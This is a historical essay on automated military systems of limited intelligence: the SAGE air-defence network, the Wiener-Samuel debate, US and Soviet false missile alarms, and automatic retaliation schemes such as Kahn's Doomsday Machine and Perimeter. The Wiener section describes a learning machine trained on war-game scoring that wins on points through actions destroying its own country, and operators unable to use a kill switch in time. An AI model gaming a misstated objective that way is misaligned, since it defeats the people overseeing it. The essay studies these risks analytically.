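# Automated systems of limited intelligence in charge of weapons: how militaries have used them, how they fail and how they are governed

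## The problem and how it was first stated, 1950 to 1960

Limited machine intelligence is software that lacks the knowledge or judgment its assigned task needs, however well it does on other tasks. Armed forces have used such software since the 1950s, when the United States built a computer network to direct its air defences. By 2026 they used it to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer drones. The danger is that commanders deploy a machine, it works as designed, and people still die because of something it could not detect or because the people around it relied on it too much.

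Suppose an army trains a program to find enemy supply trucks in aerial photographs, and on test photographs it beats the army's own analysts. Then a relief agency buys forty surplus trucks of the same make and uses them to carry flour into a besieged town. The trucks look the same from above as they did before the sale, so the program marks them as enemy trucks. An officer with a long list to get through approves the strike, and the drivers die. The program worked as designed, but nobody had given it a way to take account of the sale.

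The truck program has no aims of its own and would not resist being switched off. With better information, it would have spared the drivers. Much of the public debate about AI concerns a different danger, a highly capable system that pursues its own aims and outwits the people who try to stop it. If such a system's aims are hostile, it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

"Limited" here describes how well a machine fits its job, not how old or weak it is. A radar computer of 1960 was limited when its users wanted to know whether an unknown aircraft was hostile. A model of 2026 that excels at many tests is also limited if it lacks the one fact that matters about a target, such as who moved into a building last month. A commander can therefore make a machine limited just by giving it a new job.

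*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) asks writers to avoid the word "AI" in military debates as far as they can, because a criticism of one kind of system often fails to apply to another. This is a fair point, since a complaint about a facial-recognition service is of little use to someone judging a program that steers a swarm of drones. The paper adopts a definition under which an AI system must learn from data and improve its own behaviour, so the air-defence computers of the 1950s would not count. The risk described here applies to them anyway. The truck drivers died because a fact was missing, and a program can lack a fact whether its makers wrote its rules by hand or trained it on examples.

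### The kill chain and the people in it

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps of an attack, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Software can take over any of these steps. In the truck example, a program found the targets, an officer approved the strike and a pilot carried it out. If the army had then run the same program on photographs of the wreckage, the program would have counted forty enemy trucks destroyed. An early error carries through to the later steps unless someone at one of those steps has separate information.

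The truck program was a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends action and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Wood and colleagues place decision support within a scheme devised by the American colonel John Boyd, in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients himself, decides and acts. The software is used mainly in the first two steps, to turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and it may then rank the options for the decision. One product they discuss, MetaConstellation from the American company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media and, according to the company, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Such software does not fire weapons, but it has already shaped much of what a person considers when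 deciding.

Three terms describe a person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after activation, as with a self-guided drone that has lost contact with its operator. These terms describe only the person's authority. The officer who approved the strike on the flour trucks was in the loop, but he had neither the time nor the information to refuse. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag, so they may not use a veto even when the grounds for it are obvious.

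### SAGE, the air-defence network of the 1950s

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was an early and very large case, and it met a real need. In July 1953 the US bomber force tested the country's air defences by sending 94 aircraft against them at night and in bad weather. The exercise exposed serious inadequacies, according to Wainstein's official history, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. The Air Defense Command, which ran the Air Force's radars and interceptors, also depended on civilian volunteers to watch the sky. It thought it needed 900,000 of them but had about 100,000 active. *Sage*, by the system's designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes the methods controllers used to handle air traffic as almost identical to those of the Second World War.

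The Air Force made its case to the public in a film, *In Your Defense* (transcript in Computer History Museum, 2017). The narrator explained that supersonic bombers could come from many directions and altitudes at once, and that in a mass raid they could arrive before anyone had worked out their tracks. According to MITRE, the engineering organisation where Everett and Zraket worked, a committee under the physicist George Valley had recommended radars that transmitted their data automatically and a central computer to track aircraft and help control the weapons. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed SAGE at its Lincoln Laboratory, and IBM built the computers. At full size, the system had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres.

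Everett and colleagues explain step by step how a direction centre processed reports of an aircraft. When an aircraft came in over the Atlantic towards the Boston sector, which ran from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea, a search radar on the coast picked up its echo. Equipment at the site turned the echo into digital pulses and sent them down a telephone line at 1,300 pulses a second, while a separate radar supplied the height. Some other reports came in by teletype or telephone, and clerks put them on punched cards.

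At the centre a register collects the message until it is complete, and the system then writes it onto a rotating magnetic drum with its time of arrival. The time matters because the computer may not read the message for several seconds, and an aircraft near the speed of sound covers about a mile in five seconds. When the computer reads the message, it converts the radar's report into coordinates that all the sector's radars share.

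Each radar echo gave only a single point, so the program used a series of echoes to calculate an aircraft's position and velocity. This running record of one aircraft is called a track. The computer stored each position as a pair of numbers in a single word of memory and could work on both numbers at once, which doubled its speed on this kind of arithmetic. The whole air-defence program had 75,000 instructions. The computer ran every routine in it at least once a minute, and many every few seconds.

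Someone then has to identify the track. The computer stores the flight plans of expected friendly traffic, and an airman at a console can see tracks, boundaries and radar data on a 19-inch screen. He assigns an identification number to an aircraft by pointing a light gun, a hand-held sensor, at the screen, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. If the officers decide to intercept, they commit a weapon. The computer then predicts the point of interception, shows it on the screen and sends guidance to the fighter or missile. If the aircraft crosses into the next sector, the computer passes its track to the neighbouring centre without a telephone call.

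More than a hundred officers and airmen ran the air defence of a sector from such a centre. Everett and colleagues acknowledged that people did some of the work better than the machine. People recognised certain patterns faster and with more understanding, could relay information by voice and, most importantly, made the tactical judgments, which the designers said included identifying aircraft and committing weapons. In today's terms, SAGE kept a human in the loop for those two decisions, where a mistake would do the most harm.

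But the operators saw the sky largely as the computer presented it. Every two and a half seconds, the computer generated about two hundred different displays, filtered to suit each man's duties. It could force an urgent display onto an operator's screen, and a second, smaller screen showed him, among other things, why the computer had rejected something he had tried to do. He could call up radar data as well as finished tracks, so he did not depend entirely on the program's conclusions. But if a radar missed an aircraft or a clerk mistyped a flight plan, he might see no sign of the error at his console. SAGE could establish an aircraft's position and speed and whether someone had filed a flight plan for it. Because an airliner off its route and an enemy bomber could look much alike by those measures, the designers left identification to people, who could misidentify aircraft for the same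 reason.

This judgment was all the more serious because some of the weapons were nuclear. According to *Nuclear Armament*, an internal history by the Air Defense Command, nuclear warheads on interceptors and on the Bomarc anti-aircraft missile increased the command's ability to stop bombers many times over. A companion volume, *Bomarc and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, lists "accidental war" among the possible results of a nuclear accident with the missile, but calls the chance remote.

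The Army, which had its own anti-aircraft guns and Nike missiles, was already arguing in 1954 that the Air Force's control network was too unreliable to direct Army weapons in a crisis. In late 1955 the two services quarreled over a plan to put those weapons under SAGE. Wainstein treats this as one of many disputes over who should command what. The Army's engineering doubts may have been sound, but they also supported its claim to control its own weapons, so it is hard to say how much weight they deserve as evidence about the system.

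The Air Force bought SAGE to defend against an air raid that never came, so nobody knows how well its operators and computers would have worked together under attack. According to the Computer History Museum, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) counts nearly two dozen military command-and-control systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s. Most descended in some way from SAGE, and all were meant to apply digital electronics to nuclear war.

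### Wiener's two warnings

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at MIT, the university that developed SAGE. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of predicting an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. After the war he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and refused all further military work.

Wiener's first warning, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), was about the people who would use machines. He took up a suggestion from Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards a machine that evaluates military situations and picks the best move, and he considered this an imminent danger. He also answered a French friar, Father Dubarle, who had imagined in *Le Monde* a governing machine that would collect facts about a population, predict its likely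 behaviour and so let the state outplay everyone else. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to seize power by itself. The real danger, in the wording of the 1954 revision, was that some people would use machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over the rest. He added that leaders might not even need machines, because they could govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

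Wiener considered the machines of that time crude because they could not take into account the great range of things that people may do. He also thought that a machine that could not learn would be completely literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener feared that any machine might make decisions of this kind if its users had not examined its principles beforehand. He complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", by which he meant a grasp of what their purposes ought to be. He applied the same criticism to armies, bureaus and corporations, since a person whom an organisation uses as a cog is in effect part of a machine. This description fits an officer whose whole job is to approve a list fairly well.

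Ten years later, Wiener was more worried about the machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations without exceeding human intelligence. His example was a checkers program at IBM that adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board according to which weightings had won past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who programmed it.

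He granted that people might in principle understand any machine sooner or later, but they might do so only after the machine had finished. Human intervention works only if people can notice, understand and act before the machine does the damage. A driver who reacts too slowly, for example, hits the wall before he can stop the car.

An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. Likewise, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximise output can halt production, but may still go bankrupt if he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. Human-on-the-loop arrangements may have the same weakness, since they give the operator a switch but may not provide the information needed to decide when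 to use it.

A fast machine becomes disastrous when its purpose is badly stated. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". In the truck program, the imitation was a rule for finding trucks of a certain shape. The army wanted enemy supplies destroyed, and the rule stopped matching that purpose on the day the relief agency bought the trucks.

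Wiener thought war especially prone to this. A learning machine needs experience, but a nuclear war would probably destroy humanity before the machine had learned enough from it. Weapons would also change so quickly that old experience would soon mislead. Designers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, which use invented scoring rules. If the rule differs from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points by actions that destroy the country. Wiener expected learning machines to be used in "push-button war", and believed that automata which did not learn were probably in use already.

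Readers who worry about highly capable AI have since claimed the paper as a forerunner. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, points out that some of the paper's passages closely match the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The comparison is sound, since a badly stated purpose is also dangerous in a highly capable machine. But the war-game argument requires only a fast machine with a poor scoring rule.

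### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whom the checkers program had beaten, answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, malfunctions aside, puts out nothing that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions it derives from those by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise either believed in magic or denied that human beings have a will. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, later called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

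Samuel never changed his mind. In comments drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's concern with automation in his later years an almost paranoid obsession and objected to blaming the computer for "man's failings". Yet he endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that machines were dangerous because they gave material form to human stupidity, not because they had a will of their own, which is very close to the 1950 warning. The two men disagreed less about whether machines have their own purposes than the tone of their quarrel suggests.

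Samuel was right that the program has no intentions to blame. An inquiry into the strike on the flour trucks that examined only the software would excuse everyone responsible: the people who chose the training photographs, those who sent the program into a town full of relief traffic, and the officer who approved the list. Wiener also insisted that a man who hands his responsibility to a machine will find it coming back to him.

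Samuel's argument relies too heavily on the word "subsidiary". He could write every rule by which his checkers program changed its weights, but he lost to it, so he could not have known what it would play. A result can follow from a programmer's rules without the programmer having foreseen it, let alone wanted it. Samuel's claim is even harder to sustain for later methods. As Wood and colleagues describe, developers of decision-support systems have moved from writing rules by hand to training on large bodies of data, so much of what has been "put in" is material no single person has read through. Samuel's reply also fails to answer the argument from speed, since lacking a will does not make a machine slower.

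Wiener's argument is strongest where action is both fast and irrevocable, and much of SAGE's work was neither. An aircraft near the speed of sound takes roughly half an hour to cross 350 miles of sea, which gave officers a little time to think before they committed a weapon. Wiener also didn't address the danger of keeping slower people in charge, which was the whole case for building SAGE. An air force that plots supersonic bombers by hand may avoid a machine's literal-minded mistakes but still react too slowly to save its cities.

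By then the Air Force had a partial answer to the problem of actions that cannot be undone. In a 1958 memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published in the State Department's historical series as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, its chief of staff expected the coming missile-warning radars to report false targets. He therefore proposed launching the bombers on an unconfirmed alert, because they could turn back, and keeping the missiles on the ground, because they could not. He wrote that this would not involve "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. That was surely too confident, but it was sensible to hold that the harder an action is to undo, the less a commander should let it depend on a machine's report alone.

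## Missile-warning computers and their false alarms, 1960 to 1983

In 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff expected false targets, and they appeared in October 1960, within days of the first missile-warning radar beginning operation in Greenland. Over the next twenty years the United States added satellites, more radars and a network of computers to analyse their data. By 1980 duty officers were evaluating a possible threat to North America about twice a week. People caught the error each time and nobody fired a missile, but what allowed them to catch it differed from one alarm to the next.

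### From a rocket's heat to a conference call

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, collected the warning data. After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained how the system would detect an attack.

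Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the burning rocket motors shortly after launch and compare it with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars would then look for the missiles. A radar called PAVE PAWS would detect missiles from submarines off the east or west coast within minutes. Several minutes after that, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with stations in Greenland, Alaska and England, would detect intercontinental missiles.

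This design relies on dual phenomenology, confirming a missile warning with two sensors that depend on different physical effects. Other events on the ground or in the atmosphere can resemble a rocket motor in infrared, but few would also return a radar echo like a missile's. The designers could have made the satellites less sensitive to avoid such mistakes, at the risk of missing a launch. They kept the sensitivity and left people to judge which detections were real launches.

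Officers did this at four command posts: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four. All other sensors sent their data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD, but for the BMEWS radars he had only NORAD's results.

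If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to help the forces survive. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which included the president.

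From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, nearly seven a day, after a sensor detected a harmless event or someone moved or reconfigured a sensor. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms reached a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. One of the four came from a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, and another from four missiles that Soviet crews fired from submarines in training. The other two originated in NORAD's equipment.

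### Launch on warning

An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the Soviet Union, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could take much less. BMEWS could give about 15 minutes' notice of an intercontinental attack. The satellites were expected to extend this to perhaps 27, according to the official history by Wainstein and colleagues. The conferences, the president's decision and the orders to the missile crews all had to fit into that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, according to a memoir quoted in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents.

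Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It is tempting because missiles in silos cannot move and the enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits for proof may lose them. The president may also lose the means to order a reply, since, as Hart and Goldwater pointed out, submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. Another argument for launch on warning is deterrence, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less to gain by striking first. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a similar hope for the radars, that Soviet leaders would be less inclined to attack if American forces had time to respond.

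Forces that can survive a first strike depend less on warning. In the early 1960s planners expected Polaris missiles in submarines and Minuteman missiles in silos to provide this protection. Bombers still needed warning to escape, but commanders could recall them. In the late 1970s, however, American war plans began to include an option to launch missiles while under attack, which leaves less time to discover a computer error. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought this option weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

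### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The Air Force had asked for a BMEWS that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's account of the requirement does not mention the moon. At the station near Thule, Greenland, four fixed reflectors, each larger than a football field, sent out two flat beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile headed for North America would climb through them, and a computer would use the missile's position, course and speed to estimate where it would land.

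On 5 October 1960 the moon rose through the radar's lower beam and, 20 minutes later, through its upper beam. An echo from a missile at the limit of the radar's range would have returned in about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echoes took about two seconds and overloaded the computer, according to *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir of working at the station. The alarm at NORAD reached level five, the highest at the time.

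Popular accounts make this alarm sound closer to disaster than the official histories do. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mention this figure. Both explain that the system predicted no points of impact and that NORAD treated the alarm as false. McManus adds that staff locked the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters for several hours. That cannot be right, because the complex did not open until 1966, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

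The radar's failure was an example of brittleness, which is good performance under the conditions a system was built for and sudden failure outside them. Engineers added a device that changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so that the receiver was no longer tuned to the moon's echo when it arrived. Then vehicles near the reflectors began to cause false alarms, and later satellites and their debris did too. The engineers fixed each problem quickly, but they had learned of it from the false alarms it caused.

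### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

By the late 1970s NORAD was testing new software on the same computers that handled live warnings. Its officers had recommended a separate machine for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests appeared on the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

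The simulation was part of a software test, according to the National Security Archive. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure, so it remains unclear how the test data got into the live warning system.

At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Crews in the Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the displays showed a recognisable pattern of attack, as one would expect of a simulation. Officers could not rely on the displays to reveal the error. They checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. According to an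 official account held by the National Security Archive, direct lines from the sensors let officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice anomalies in less than sixty seconds.

NORAD then got its separate test facility, which cost $16 million. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and received a reply calling his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He told his superiors that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

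### The circuit that produced 2s, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that prepared these messages began to fail. The fault put 2s in some of the spaces at random, and the errors were not the same at every post.

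At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and within seconds the number jumped to 200. SAC's officers called NORAD, where nobody could see any sign of an attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so the false numbers never appeared there. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

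In less than two minutes, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared and then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, with the BMEWS radars listed as the source. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

Officers at all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. They gave Hart and Goldwater's investigation three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. The senators say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took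 off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings recurred. A program NORAD had installed to stop them did not work in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, probably by mistake, since the senators do not count one and Brown's memorandum mentions only a missile display conference. Investigators blamed the circuit, though Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

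NORAD removed all missile numbers from the line-check message and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC had ordered its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed first.

The former CIA director Robert Gates tells the best-known story about these alarms in his memoir. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because Forden has the November alarm starting shortly before 9 a.m., whereas the June alarm began in the middle of the night and the faulty circuit behind it could have produced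 the number 2,200.

### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to explain why officers should doubt an alarm even when their equipment is good. For a missile warning it reads:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

In this illustrative example, only the number of alarms comes from the senators, and the other figures are assumptions. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a real attack always causes an alarm. The 147 possible threats occurred over 547 days, or about 0.27 a day. At that rate, 100,000 days would produce about 27,000 false alarms and one real one, so the chance of an attack after a single alarm is about 1 in 27,000.

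If a second sensor never misses an attack, gives a false report once in 1,000 checks, and errs independently of the first, it would wrongly confirm about 27 of the 27,000 false alarms and correctly confirm the one real attack. When both sensors report missiles, the chance of an attack is therefore 1 in 28, or about 3.6 percent. This is nearly a thousand times the chance after the first alarm alone, but a false alarm is still far more likely.

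The answer depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack before the reports arrive. If a crisis had raised that chance to 1 in 100 a day, the same two reports would raise it to about 97 percent. An officer in a crisis might therefore reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from one who saw the same reports in a quiet month.

The calculation also assumes that the two sensors fail independently. A fault in a circuit that carries both the satellite report and the radar report to the same screen can produce two false reports at once. If the first report is false, the chance that the second is also false may then be close to 1 instead of 1 in 1,000. In that case, nearly all 27,000 false alarms pass the check, and the chance of an attack stays at about 1 in 27,000. An officer who believes he has two independent confirmations will overestimate that chance nearly a thousandfold.

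This is roughly what SAC faced on 3 June 1980, when its screen attributed 2,020 missiles to radars that had detected none. Dual phenomenology could not help as long as the officers looked only at NORAD's messages. They needed data that bypassed the faulty equipment, and they got it from the satellites and PAVE PAWS. If a satellite would miss only one attack in 100, the lack of a warning from it is strong evidence, reducing the chance of a real attack from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 2.7 million. Officers would face the same problem with any software that merges several sensors into one picture, including the AI that some planners now want in warning systems.

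### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

In 1983 the Soviet Union had a new satellite warning system, designed to avoid false alarms from reflected light. Forden explains that American satellites looked down on the Earth's surface, while the Soviet ones watched its edge, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Light from clouds or snow would also have to pass through a good deal of atmosphere to reach them. But shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September that year, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor, and the system reported several launches.

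Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. By his own account in press interviews, he refused to pass the alert to his superiors because nobody starts a war with only five missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, so he took the small number as evidence of a fault in the new system.

Petrov's judgment was sound, but it depended on the false alarm showing only a few missiles. Forden thinks that if the glint had looked like hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own. Petrov's reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack, if the United States had begun with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system, in the same decade, in large part because it feared such a strike.

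The Soviet Union later put satellites into a different orbit, apparently to view the missile fields from a second angle. This is a weaker check than dual phenomenology because the satellites in both orbits detect the same light from a rocket's flames. However, the sun is unlikely to blind both at once.

### Whether the system worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people correctly evaluated the false information from the electronics and prevented any irrevocable step. The senators denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. They considered it prudent to have started the bombers' engines, since an attack would have required many further decisions. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. An international crisis is less serious than a nuclear war, so the two assessments may both be right.

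In three of the four alarms that Forden discusses, satellites helped to show that no attack was under way. Without them, officers would have had fewer ways to refute a false report.

The sociologist Charles Perrow took a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may increase the risk, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The line-check message of 1980 fits his argument well. NORAD sent it to make communications more reliable, but when a cheap circuit failed, the message carried a false report of a nuclear attack.

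The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the National Security Archive's summary, he faults defence officials for blaming a chip or a careless operator when the alarms pointed to deeper problems in the design of the command system. He also argues that people might have reacted more dangerously if relations with Moscow had been worse, or if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since the Soviet submarine launches that caused a threat assessment conference took place on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the circuit failed. If the two had happened together, the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed false numbers.

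After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and raise their own, which the Americans would then detect. That would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent though neither side intended it to. A Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The senators and Sagan both expected more false alarms, but they differed over how far to trust the people who had caught the earlier ones. Four threat assessment conferences are too few to settle this. Even officers who misjudged one such conference in ten would get four in a row right about two-thirds of the time. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it predicts an accident but not when it will happen. GAO, moreover, judged that the failures of November and June had been preventable. Perrow's argument seems strongest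 where launch on warning is in force, because a policy of firing early cuts into the time that the conferences gave people to compare their data.

People can also mistake a real attack for a false alarm. Brown wrote to Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had preceded it. They also recommended keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it.

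False events were still occurring in September 1985 despite the repairs, and the computers at NORAD and the other commands did not process data identically, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985). In June 1980, disagreement between command posts was one of the three signs that the missiles were not real. If computers at different posts can also give different results from genuine data, officers have less reason to treat a disagreement as proof of a false alarm.

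## Automatic retaliation and missile-defence software, from 1960

In every false alarm from 1960 to 1983, officers had the chance to decide that the machine was wrong. Some strategists saw this as a weakness, because an enemy might be more willing to attack if it hoped to kill those officers and their leaders, or hoped that they would hesitate. A machine that retaliates by itself removes that hope, but it would also retaliate after a false alarm.

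### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this reasoning to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he later founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable.

Kahn then imagined a device that would score well on most of these. In the extract that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the device costs about $10 billion, sits deep underground and has the sole function of destroying all human life. A computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States and sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would cause his own death, and he could not hope that the Americans would lose their nerve. Kahn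 set aside coding errors for the sake of argument, though he called them an important technical consideration.

He rejected the device because nobody could control it. Deterrence may fail, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving political leaders the trigger would not have satisfied him either, because he thought no government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world.

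Kahn also imagined a more ambitious version, with a computer well informed about world affairs. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the machine would destroy the world if the Soviets committed any of them. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine, so it would be impossible to obey both.

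Kahn had half expected some colonel to draw up a formal requirement for a Doomsday Machine, and was surprised that no official he spoke to found the idea acceptable. He worried more about what he called a Homicide Pact, in which each side arranges to destroy the other automatically. It had many of the same faults in a milder form, and he thought it dangerous because some people no longer considered it bizarre. Stanley Kubrick borrowed the Doomsday Machine for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), as Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls in an extract published by WTTW.

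### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Colonel Valery Yarynich had the job of perfecting this "partially automatic" system, which went on combat duty in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Yarynich and from the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the period called *The Dead Hand*.

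IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives the usual account of how Perimeter works. The system does nothing until the country's leaders switch it on in a crisis. It then checks for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, a weaker source because it is an opinion article, lists sensors for light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.

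If the sensors register an explosion, the system tests its links to the war room of the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, because officials who could order retaliation are presumably still alive. If the links have failed, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

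*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes a bunker crew of three officers. They can launch command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders and codes directly to the missile units in their silos, even if the attack has destroyed the land lines.

Using several kinds of sensors protects against error in much the same way as dual phenomenology. An earthquake shakes the ground and may break cables, but it produces no flash or radiation. The dead line is weaker evidence, because a cable may simply have broken. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could set off all the sensors and cut the links while most of the leadership was still alive.

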